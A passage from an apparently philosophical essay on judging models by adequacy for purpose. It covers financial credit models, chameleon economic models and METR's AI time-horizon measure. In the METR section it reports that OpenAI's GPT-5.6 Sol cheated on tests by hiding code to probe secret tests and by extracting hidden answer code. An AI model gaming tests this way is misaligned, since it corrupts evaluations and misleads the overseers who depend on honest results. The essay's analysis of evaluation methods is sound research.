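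The objection closest to the dispute over fidelity is that Parker gives ease of use the same weight as accuracy, although accuracy matters most in the long run. According to this objection, the practical obstacles will disappear as computers improve, and the most faithful models will then serve nearly every purpose. Parker accepts that faithful models are often desirable, but she replies that some obstacles, such as the limits of human understanding, may never disappear, and that scientists have to choose a model today. She adds that her standard also covers people who want an accurate representation for its own sake, since that can be a purpose too.

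These answers work, but they give fidelity a larger role than the word "purpose" suggests. The Rhine planners, like a government considering an untried tax, had no record of success to rely on, so a good part of their case for the model was that it represented the right features of the delta.

### When data makers and data users are different people

Parker later extended her view to data. In *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) define a data model as a data set, graph or similar product that researchers make by processing other data. They want scientists to judge it by how well it serves its purpose instead of how closely it mirrors the world. Suppose a rain gauge shows 35 millimetres on a windy day, when it catches less rain than falls. A meteorologist who knows the wind speed can correct the reading to find out how much rain fell. Another,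 who already knows the rainfall, can use the same reading to work out the wind speed.

Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good evaluation tool when the people who generate data are separated from those who use it. She supports this with a case from research on the microbiome, the community of microbes living in a place such as the human gut, and proposes splitting the term "data model" into three.

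Researchers identify the microbes in a sample by reading fragments of their DNA. Suppose the sample contains 100 cells each of two species, and one species has twice as much DNA per cell. A program that counts fragments will report that this species makes up about 67 per cent of the sample, while a program that corrects for the amount of DNA per cell will report 50 per cent. Both numbers are right, because the first measures the species' share of the DNA and the second measures its share of the cells. According to the Center for Microbiome Innovation's *Pondering Problems in Probing Profilers* (2021), researchers have often ignored differences in what such programs report, which can lead to very different interpretations of the same data.

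The laboratory that processed the sample knows which program it used but may not know what anyone will use the percentages for. A doctor who downloads them ten years later knows her purpose but may not know which program produced them. Without both facts, neither can judge whether the data are adequate. Bokulich and Parker, who stress that a dataset's history matters to its later use, could reply that the doctor can judge once she learns how the laboratory processed the data. The standard then holds in principle, but how well anyone can apply it depends on the records that accompany the data.

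### What an informed user has to know

The same problem arises whenever people use a model they did not build. To judge whether it suits their purpose, they have to know which parts are false, how much the result they want depends on those parts, and where the model has been tested.

Knowing a model's simplifications or its track record is of limited use alone. A forecaster may know that her storm surge model makes the coastline smoother than it really is, but that doesn't help much until she learns that the smoothing changes the predicted surge by 5 centimetres on an open beach and by a metre at the head of a narrow bay. If the model has been right about 40 storms, but all 40 struck open beaches, she still has little reason to trust it in the bay.

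A user can be informed about a model without being able to build it. The forecaster could learn all this from a page of notes, if the modeller were honest and knew the answers. But she also needs to be free to act on what she learns, and the history of one credit risk model shows how badly things can go when people lack that freedom.

### How the Gaussian copula works

Banks used the Gaussian copula to estimate how likely many borrowers were to default at once. In *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spears (2014) trace the idea to Oldrich Vasicek, who worked out a simple version between 1987 and 1991.

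Suppose a bank has lent the same amount to each of a very large number of companies, and each has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting within five years. Vasicek's model in effect gives every company a score:

score = √ρ × economy + √(1 − ρ) × own luck.

"Economy" is a number that all the companies share, and "own luck" is a separate number for each. Both come from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between any two companies' scores is ρ. A company defaults if its score is below −2.05, which happens 2 per cent of the time.

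For any given state of the economy, the share of companies that default is

N((−2.05 − √ρ × economy) ÷ √(1 − ρ)),

where N(z) is the chance that a number from this normal distribution is less than z. If ρ is 0.3, an average economy (a value of 0) produces defaults by 0.7 per cent of companies. If the economy's value is −2, and it is that low or lower only about one time in 44, nearly 13 per cent default.

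A copula is a mathematical function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. The actuary and statistician David Li took the idea from work on pensions for married couples. Insurers had assumed that a husband's death doesn't affect when his wife will die, although people are more likely to die after losing a spouse. Three researchers used copulas to allow for this, and found that doing so lowered the value of a joint pension by about 5 per cent. Li saw that a company's default resembles a death, and he used copulas to model when companies default as well as whether they do.

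The main use was pricing collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make one, a bank gathers loans or bonds into a pool and sells investors claims on it, called tranches. Holders of the lowest tranche take the first losses and receive the most interest. Suppose the lower tranches absorb losses of up to 20 per cent of the pool, and lenders recover nothing from a borrower who defaults. The chance that the senior tranche loses money is then as follows:

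| Correlation (ρ) | Each borrower has a 2% chance of default | Each borrower has a 10% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Almost nil | Almost nil |
| 0.1 | 0.004% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 17% |

The senior tranche is safe if borrowers are nearly independent, because bad luck for some averages out against good luck for others, but not if they tend to default together. An investor who believes the figure of 0.7 per cent is relying heavily on both ρ and the chance of default, neither of which is easy to measure.

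### Why quants kept a model they distrusted

In *Recipe for Disaster*, the journalist Salmon (2009) wrote that Li's formula had helped bring down the financial system, and that people had largely ignored warnings about its limits because it was making them so much money. His account suggests that users trusted a model they didn't understand. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) interviewed 114 people in these markets, including 29 quants, the mathematical specialists who build and run banks' models. Their paper, *A device for being able to book P&L*, reports that the quants knew the model's faults and kept using it.

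The best evidence comes from interviews held before the crisis of 2007 and 2008 gave people a reason to claim they had always doubted the model. Five of the eight quants interviewed in that period gave an opinion of it, and four were unfavourable. When asked why he found it unsatisfactory, one answered, "I shall begin; we shall see if we run out of tape." Even the fifth, who came closest to defending the model, admitted that it underestimates extreme events. Five people is a very small sample, and quants are probably more sceptical than the traders around them. After an earlier upset in May 2005, a banker told the *Financial Times* that people had thought the models almost infallible.

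The quants' main complaint was easy to check. Every tranche of a CDO is a claim on the same pool, so their prices should all imply the same correlation. But to match market prices, quants always had to use a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the middle ones.

They kept the model because it served other purposes. Traders at different banks used it to communicate with one another. Because prices might move overnight, two traders arranging a complicated deal at five in the afternoon would agree on a correlation of, say, 12 per cent and work out the price in the morning. This worked only if both used much the same model.

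The model also affected traders' pay. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for 100 when it is worth 95. He wants the bank to record the profit of 5 immediately, so that it counts towards this year's bonus. If the bank spreads the profit over ten years, most of it will appear after he has left. Auditors would accept immediate profit only if the bank had a credible estimate of the deal's value and had protected itself against price changes. The easiest way to satisfy them was to use the same model as everybody else. One quant called the model "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

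A quant with a better model would have had trouble using it. Other banks would still have set prices with the Gaussian copula, so the trades that protected his bank according to his model would have looked wrong to its risk controllers. They might also have lost money for years before he was proved right. Even J.P. Morgan, whose staff developed the version of the copula that became standard, didn't adopt it internally until a year later, and did so because everyone else had.

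By Parker's definition, the Gaussian copula was adequate for booking profits and agreeing deals. That is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to judge models by purpose alone, because the definition covers whether a model does a job, but not whether anyone should want the job done or who will bear the losses if it goes wrong. Schulte and Aston (2025), in *Towards principled adequacy for purpose in choosing evaluation methods*, apply Parker's ideas to the choice of evaluation methods and argue that people choosing a method need to consider values as well as the question they want to answer.

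### The investors who relied on ratings

MacKenzie and Spears found that the quants' own departments often had large losses, around a billion dollars, but that a global bank can survive a loss of that size. The fatal losses came from CDOs made out of mortgage securities. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

Many buyers of these CDOs relied on the credit rating agencies to judge them. The agencies used simpler, related models and treated a pool of mortgage securities almost like a pool of company debt. In 2001 Standard & Poor's adopted a correlation of 0.3 for mortgage securities of the same kind, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry. The agencies estimated the chance of default from records of a period in which house prices rose almost continuously and there was only one fairly mild recession.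 In the table above, which simplifies what they did, a mistake about the chance of default is even more dangerous than a mistake about correlation. If the true chance is 10 per cent instead of 2, with ρ at 0.3, the senior tranche is about 21 times as likely to lose money.

A buyer who saw only the top rating, AAA, could not tell which assumptions were doubtful, how much the rating depended on them, or that nobody had tried the method when house prices were falling. MacKenzie once asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model the firm had used. He got a blank stare because the firm had not used one of its own.

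Sellers, by contrast, often understood the ratings very well. They could download Standard & Poor's program and check whether a planned CDO would get a large AAA tranche. Some used optimisation software to find the pools that paid the most interest and still passed, and investors usually consider the highest-paying securities the riskiest. Sellers' use of the model therefore helped to make it wrong. Lucas had warned that people change their behaviour when policy changes, and here sellers changed theirs in response to the model.

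MacKenzie and Spears conclude that it would be unreasonable to blame the formula itself for the crisis, since it had very different effects in banks and in rating agencies. Their argument is persuasive, but it doesn't excuse the people who used the formula. If a model is safe only among people who know its faults, there needs to be some way to restrict it to those people or to report its faults along with its results.

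### Chameleon models

In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) complains that economists often lose track of the faults in models used for policy as they pass the results on. He calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but people still apply its conclusions to the economy without enough criticism. When people want to influence policy, they present the model as a description of the world. If a critic questions its assumptions, they answer that it's only a model and that all models simplify.

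A model's result can be mistaken for a fact about the economy without anyone being dishonest. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's account of how this usually begins. An economist builds a "bookshelf model", whose terms sound like things in the real world and whose assumptions aren't so absurd that readers reject them at once. Other people then report her result without saying that it holds only under those assumptions, and after a few repetitions it sounds like a finding about the actual economy.

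One of Pfleiderer's examples is *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks*, a paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz. Leverage means financing a business mainly with debt. A bank with £100 of assets and £95 of debt fails if its assets lose more than 5 per cent of their value, so regulators try to limit how much banks borrow. DeAngelo and Stulz proved that heavy borrowing is best for banks in a model without taxes, deposit insurance or conflicts of interest between a bank's managers and the people who finance it. They stated these omissions openly, but the title doesn't mention them. One of the main reasons for limiting banks' debt is that a government that insures deposits has to pay if a bank fails, and the model leaves this out.

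Pfleiderer argues that a model should pass through a filter before anyone applies it to policy. In the conclusion to his essay, which himaginary's *カメレオン* (2014) reproduces, he says that economists shouldn't ignore important background knowledge about the real world. A model, he writes, is only an argument that certain conclusions follow from certain assumptions. If we already know that a conclusion depends on a badly wrong assumption, we can reject the conclusion as a guide to policy without waiting for a statistical test.

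Pfleiderer rejects the reply that all models deserve equal standing until a decisive test has been done. He is right, because decisive tests are rare in economics and it is too easy to build a model for almost any conclusion. An economist can start with the result she wants and look for assumptions that imply it, a practice Pfleiderer calls theoretical cherry-picking. He also dismisses the defences that a model is elegant or that its assumptions are standard in the literature. Even if true, these defences give a government no reason to believe the model.

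How well the filter works depends on the knowledge used to apply it. A banker and a regulator may disagree about how much deposit insurance encourages risky lending, but they can look for evidence about that, which is better than arguing about whether models in general may have unrealistic assumptions. Cathy O'Neil adds in *Chameleon models* (2014), on her blog mathbabe, that assumptions matter more as the stakes rise. Parker's standard has the same implication, since the more harm a mistake could do, the more evidence a user should want that the model is adequate.

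### Leaving model-land

In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), the modeller Erica Thompson and the statistician Leonard Smith describe a related mistake that people can make even when nobody is misusing the model. Model-land is the set of simplifications that make up a model. A probability of 0.7 per cent that is correct in model-land is correct in the real world only if those simplifications hold there.

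Thompson and Smith first ask how often anyone can check a model's answers. Forest Policy Pub, a blog about managing forests, quotes their distinction between weather-like and climate-like tasks. A weather model makes a forecast every six hours, so after five years its users have about 7,300 forecasts to compare with what happened. Predicting an exchange rate at the end of each day is also weather-like. In a climate-like task, there may be only one forecast, or the system may have changed by the time anyone asks the same question again. One example is predicting what would happen to the euro if Greece stopped using it.

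They use the term "Big Surprise" for an important event that a model can't reproduce. A model's probabilities always depend on the world working the way the model assumes. A Big Surprise means that this assumption was false, not just that the forecast was less accurate.

A user can make some allowance for this. Suppose an investor accepts the figure of 0.7 per cent for the senior tranche, but thinks there is one chance in ten that the borrowers' true chance of default is 10 per cent, in which case the tranche has a 15 per cent chance of losing money. Her overall estimate should be

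0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 15 ≈ 2.1 per cent,

three times what the model gave her. But she can do this only for failures she has thought of. For the rest she has to leave a margin that no calculation will supply.

Thompson and Smith describe two ways out of model-land. For weather-like tasks, people can test forecasts repeatedly against events and stop using the model where it fails. For climate-like tasks, they have to rely on expert judgement about how far to trust the model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in its 2013 report. Its scientists took the range that contained 90 per cent of their models' results for warming by the end of the century and called it only "likely", which in the report means a probability of at least 66 per cent. They had no formula for lowering the probability, but judged that the models might all be wrong in ways that their agreement didn't reveal.

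A weakness of expert judgement is that the experts have often spent their careers with the models they are judging. Thompson and Smith offer questions that anyone can ask these experts. One is whether a model is adequate for its purpose, since even the best available model may be too poor to use. Another is whether the system being modelled responds to the forecasts, as the mortgage market did to the ratings. A third is whether the model helps people understand the system, or has become so complex that they use it in place of understanding.

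Being able to test a model helps only if someone does. Readers of Forest Policy Pub recalled FORPLAN, a program the US Forest Service used to plan how much timber it could cut. Foresters could have checked its forecasts by measuring tree growth every few years. One reader complained that the agency had never invested enough in monitoring to find out whether the program's predictions were right.

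## Measures of AI capability as models

Measurements can depend on a model as much as forecasts do. A spring balance measures how far a spring has stretched, and its scale can be marked in kilograms only because a known law relates stretch to weight. Researchers who measure AI capability need a similar link, but theirs is much less well established. If an AI system answers 70 out of 100 exam questions correctly, that score is only a count. To say how much better the system is than one that scored 60, or how it compares with one that took a different exam, researchers need a model of how ability and difficulty combine to produce scores.

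The best-known model of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests how capable and how dangerous AI systems are. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring a system by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The time horizon doesn't measure how long a system can work on its own, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

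### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's researchers first choose the tasks. The original suite had 170, nearly all related to software. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

Next, the researchers time skilled people on the tasks. They exclude failed attempts and take the geometric mean of the remaining times, which keeps a few very slow people from dominating the result. If one programmer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The researchers had no usable times for 21 of the original tasks, so they estimated them.

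They then run the AI system on each task several times, usually eight in the original study, and record every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fit a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes people time t, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The researchers choose the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and they give less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

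On the original suite, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. METR put its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, and by 289 minutes the odds have fallen to 1 to 1, so

β = ln 4 ÷ 3.42 ≈ 0.41 per doubling.

In other words, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. With h and β known, the curve gives a horizon for any success rate:

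| Success rate | Length of task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

A programmer who can test the system's work quickly and throw away the failures may care about the 50% figure. Someone who can't check the work, or can't tolerate a mistake, needs one of the lower rows. The choice of success rate can also change which system looks better. Suppose another system has a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5, at 3 hours, but its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its 80% horizon is then 45 minutes, well above Opus 4.5's 27 minutes.

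The first and last rows of the table are extrapolations, and nobody should rely on them. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. In notes on the measure's limits, one of the main authors at METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. He adds that even the 80% figure partly depends on the 50% figure, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers.

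### What METR idealises

The curve predicts success from task length alone. But a task can be long because it is difficult or because it is tedious, and some tasks are much harder for AI systems than for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. A user who reads "50%" as the chance of success on her own two-hour task may therefore be badly wrong, because GPT-5 may always fail at that task.

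The differences between kinds of work are even larger. When METR applied the method to tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

METR also chose tasks that people can do with little background knowledge. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues used a few real jobs from one of METR's own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93. The AI systems never completed it in about 30 attempts. Across these jobs, they did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A time horizon therefore compares an AI system with a capable newcomer rather than an experienced employee.

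A computer program marks every task, so the suite leaves out work whose quality takes judgement to assess. Few of the tasks punish a single mistake, and none involve other people. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks lasting a minute or more on 16 such features of "messy" real work. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After adjusting for task length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower.

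The last idealisation is now the most pressing. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them take 8 hours or more, and it had timed people on only 5 of those 31. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or more. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tracker had no newer entry by mid-August.

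### How far the answer depends on the analysis

The choice of analysis matters more because there are so few long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reanalyses the same data using other reasonable methods. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent systems' 50% horizons |
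|---|---|
| Drawing a different set of similar tasks | Often anything from half to double |
| Fitting a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has published | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but possibly 0 to 60% |
| Treating every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |

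Most of these changes lower the horizon but leave it within METR's published uncertainty range, which is very wide (about 2 to 21 hours for Opus 4.5 on the original suite).

One test shows how the model's error on short tasks can distort its estimate for long ones. When the researcher changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the system's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve treats failures on very easy tasks as almost impossible, but Opus 4.6 occasionally fails at them. The fit can allow for these failures only by flattening the whole curve. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50 per cent, which raises the estimated horizon.

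METR's study also found that curves with the same slope for every AI system best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. The systems almost certainly differ in slope, but estimating a separate slope for each added more error than it removed. The ecologists found the same problem with ice-free days when they had only 20 years of data.

### Three horizons for one system

Whichever curve evaluators choose, they must still decide what should count as a success. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected it cheating more often than any other public system it had run in the same set-up. On some tasks Sol hid code in its interim answers to find out what the secret tests contained. On another it extracted the hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

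| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As if the attempt hadn't happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

These rules suit different purposes. An employer who wants the work done as instructed should count cheating as failure, which is METR's standard practice. Someone who wants to know how hard a task Sol could do honestly has a more difficult problem, because an attempt that involved cheating doesn't show whether Sol could have succeeded without it. Discarding those attempts avoids counting them as either success or failure, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

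METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems, relying on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible judgement, but because METR used the trend to interpret Sol's results, those results are not further evidence for the trend.

Other researchers have run out of difficult tasks too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates a different time horizon, for problems that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which made the usual curve less appropriate. To get a rough estimate, the post added ten invented benchmarks with longer tasks.

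### Level, trend and public reading

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that these problems are bad enough for people to stop using the measure. He objects that the tasks are contrived, that METR timed about three people per task and found most of them through its staff's contacts, and that it paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. (It also paid bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on a task received the speed bonus.)

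Some of these faults would change the level of the horizons without changing the trend. If the contractors took twice as long as necessary on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the ratios between systems' horizons would be unchanged. The messiness of real work also seems to affect mainly the level. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier half of the tasks. However, none of METR's tasks were very messy, so these results can't show whether success rates rose similarly on very messy work.

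Witkin replies that the errors may not be proportional. He expects that real experts would save a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, and if so, the trend is wrong too. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 4 minutes to 256 in 42 months, which is six doublings, or one every 7 months. If experts would need 4 minutes for the short tasks but only 64 for the long ones, there have been four doublings, or one every 10½ months.

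He is right that this would matter, but the little evidence available points the other way. METR's maintainers were 14 to 19 times as fast as contractors on jobs that took the maintainers 5 minutes, but only about 5½ times as fast on one that took them 20. This makes sense if newcomers spend a fixed amount of time learning the code. Horizons measured in maintainers' time might therefore have grown faster than METR reported. Kwa and colleagues found something similar with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs for which other people had guessed how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. The guesses were far below the contractors' times for the easiest repairs, but about right for repairs of 1 to 4 hours. Horizons based on these guesses doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for systems of the same period on METR's own tasks. Both comparisons involve only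 a handful of jobs, so they show that the trend could be wrong, but not in which direction.

METR's update confirms that the trend depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged the suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest systems.

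Training for the test could also distort the trend, because it would raise the scores of recent systems most. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the topics of the tasks are public, so a company could train its systems on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. It adds that the progress of 2025 took place between 1 and 4 hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Most systems do about equally well with or without the published tasks, which is some evidence that they haven't memorised the answers. They could still have been trained on the topics, though, since the unpublished tasks cover the same ones. METR's author concedes that companies can train a system on anything a program can mark, so a fair test has to be more realistic than the exercises the companies build for themselves.

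The wide uncertainty ranges mostly affect comparisons over short periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the graph shows a trend over several years, but criticises it for not separating GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later and obviously better. METR's author replies that comparisons between systems are somewhat more reliable than their separate ranges suggest, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every system's score. But he also thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new system is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the last one.

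Witkin exaggerates when he says that we learn almost nothing from the measure. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds, so Opus 4.5's was nearly 9,000 times as long. If METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks tenfold relative to the short ones, the increase would still be nearly 900-fold. METR's author says that the long-run slope always mattered more than any one system's horizon. The measure is much better for estimating that slope than for deciding what work to hand over to an AI system.

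Other complaints concern how people interpret the graph. Many readers assume that a system with an 8-hour horizon can do a day's work in any job. METR explicitly denies this in its tracker, but people usually share the graph without the explanation, which makes it what Pfleiderer would call a chameleon. Witkin also blames METR, with some justification, because METR referred in its own summary to "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" without mentioning that they fail half the time.

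### Realism and the features that matter

Tasks that are unlike real work can be made more realistic, but some of the ways they resemble real work may not matter. In episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, host Daniel Filan asked David Rein of METR whether tasks should be economically useful in themselves or only mimic the important features of the work. His example was a hard METR task that involves breaking a weakened version of an old method for scrambling data. The task looks nothing like AI research but may require some of the same abilities.

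Rein answered that there is a trade-off between simple, artificial tasks and realistic ones. Artificial tasks can isolate one skill and show exactly where a system fails, for example by measuring how many times it can repeat a basic step before going wrong. Realistic tasks, such as repairing a fault that somebody reported, give results that people can interpret directly. He leans towards realism because AI systems' abilities are so uneven that success on an artificial task may not carry over to anything else.

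Tasks taken from real work may lose the features that matter. SWE-bench, of which SWE-bench Verified is a subset, uses real repairs but relies on automatic tests to check whether each one worked. Rein has been examining whether these tests reject good repairs that differ from the original programmer's, or accept repairs that break something else. Much of the difficulty of real work is finding out what needs doing, and clear instructions remove that difficulty even when the task itself is real. One of Rein's colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy.

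A test needs to preserve whatever makes the work hard for an AI system, but it can distort the rest, as the Underground diagram does. Passengers know which features of the diagram they need, but METR's researchers don't yet know which features make the work hard, so realism is partly a way to avoid leaving out an important one.

### A scale for capability

There may also be no natural scale for capability. Filan asked Rein about multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a certain type of differential equation. People who can do these tasks might need a couple of minutes for either, but the equation seems harder. Rein said that METR deliberately leaves out expertise. AI systems already do well on questions that few people can answer, yet fail at simple errands, and he hopes that the time a human needs comes closer to measuring the ability to complete a job.

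Filan compared the problem to the invention of the thermometer. To mark a scale, scientists needed something whose temperature was always the same, but they couldn't check this without a thermometer. Some early proposals, such as the hottest day of summer, were clearly unsuitable. METR's fixed points are the times people take to complete tasks, which vary with who the people are and how METR treats their failures. Kwa and colleagues calculated their own contractors' time horizon in the same way as an AI system's and got about 1.5 hours, although the contractors could spend up to 8 hours on a task. They think this figure is too low because many people gave up early or lacked the right expertise. An AI system with a 2-hour horizon is therefore not necessarily more capable than the contractors.

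The choice of scale affects claims about the speed of progress, but not which of two systems is better at the tasks. A time horizon that doubles every seven months accelerates when measured in hours, but its logarithm grows at a constant rate. Any claim that AI progress is accelerating should therefore specify the scale. Hours of human work are a reasonable choice because employers already know what an hour costs them.

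### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI avoids timing people altogether. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, on the assumption that a single hidden ability largely determines how well a system does on all of them:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. The curve is the same as METR's, with ability in place of the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty in place of the logarithm of task length. But METR measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch infers both ability and difficulty from the scores. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who took different exams.

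Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and three systems have these results:

| System | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Inferred ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 73% | 1 |
| C | Not tested | 88% | 2 |

B is one unit above A on either benchmark, and the benchmarks differ by one unit in difficulty. This places C two units above A and implies that C would score about 95 per cent on the easier benchmark, which it never took. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the numbers are arbitrary until someone fixes two points on the scale. Epoch did this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

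Epoch can use far more data this way, and it can compare systems that have never taken the same test. But its units are hard to interpret, since nobody knows what ten points are worth in hours or money. One system's score can also change when researchers add results for others. METR made the opposite choice. A co-author of METR's paper, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that they needed a measure people could interpret, even though it makes poor use of data. The assumption of a single ability is also doubtful. Two systems can have the same score even if one is excellent at mathematics and poor at operating a computer, and the other is the reverse.

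If the index and the time horizon both show rapid progress, each supports the other to the extent that their errors are independent. The index uses no human times, so errors in METR's human times can't affect it, and agreement would be good evidence that the contractors' pay or contacts didn't create the trend. Agreement would be much weaker evidence about ordinary work, because both measures test many of the same companies' systems, mostly on tidy questions with easily marked answers, and companies train their systems on questions of that kind. Both could therefore overstate progress on ordinary work and still agree. Robustness analysis has the same weakness when all the models share a mistake.

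A more independent check would observe people doing their own jobs. METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. Rein said that the tools slowed them down by about 20 per cent on average, and that the developers were bad at judging how much the tools had helped. He thinks this conflicts less than it seems to with the fast rise in horizons, and the trial tested tools much weaker than those of 2026. But the trial made him less sure that a horizon of a week or more would mean people could hand over a week's work.

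## Forecasting models of AI progress

A time horizon describes AI systems that already exist. To forecast when AI will be able to do a particular job, a modeller has to choose how to extend a trend past the data and which point on it means that AI can do the job. Forecasters have made both choices very differently, and a small change in either can move the predicted date by years.

### Biological anchors

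Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, produced an influential forecast of AI progress in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she wanted to know when people would first build "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model compared the computation needed to train such a system with how much companies would be able to afford.

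Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra averaged several guesses, most of them based on biology. One started from the computation a human brain performs, and another from the computation performed by all animal brains throughout evolution. To estimate what companies could afford, she projected their spending, the price of computing, and how much better algorithms would reduce the computation needed to train an equally good system. The resulting dates centred on the 2050s.

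In 2026, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traced the error mainly to algorithmic progress. Alexander reports that Cotra expected better methods to make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, but Epoch AI's figures put the increase at about 3 times. Because of this and some smaller errors, Cotra's forecast had effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for how well people use it) growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7.

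Suppose training transformative AI takes a trillion times as much effective computation as was available at the start. If effective computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, companies reach that level in nearly 22 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress reduces this to 13 years, and correcting everything reduces it to a little under 12.

Cotra said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major component of her forecast. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not yet work on it directly. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image-recognition system had become easy.

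Many critics focused on the strange biological guesses. But Alexander says that keeping only the most plausible one, which is based on the human brain, hardly changes the answer. In Box's terms, the result was not very sensitive to errors in the guesses.

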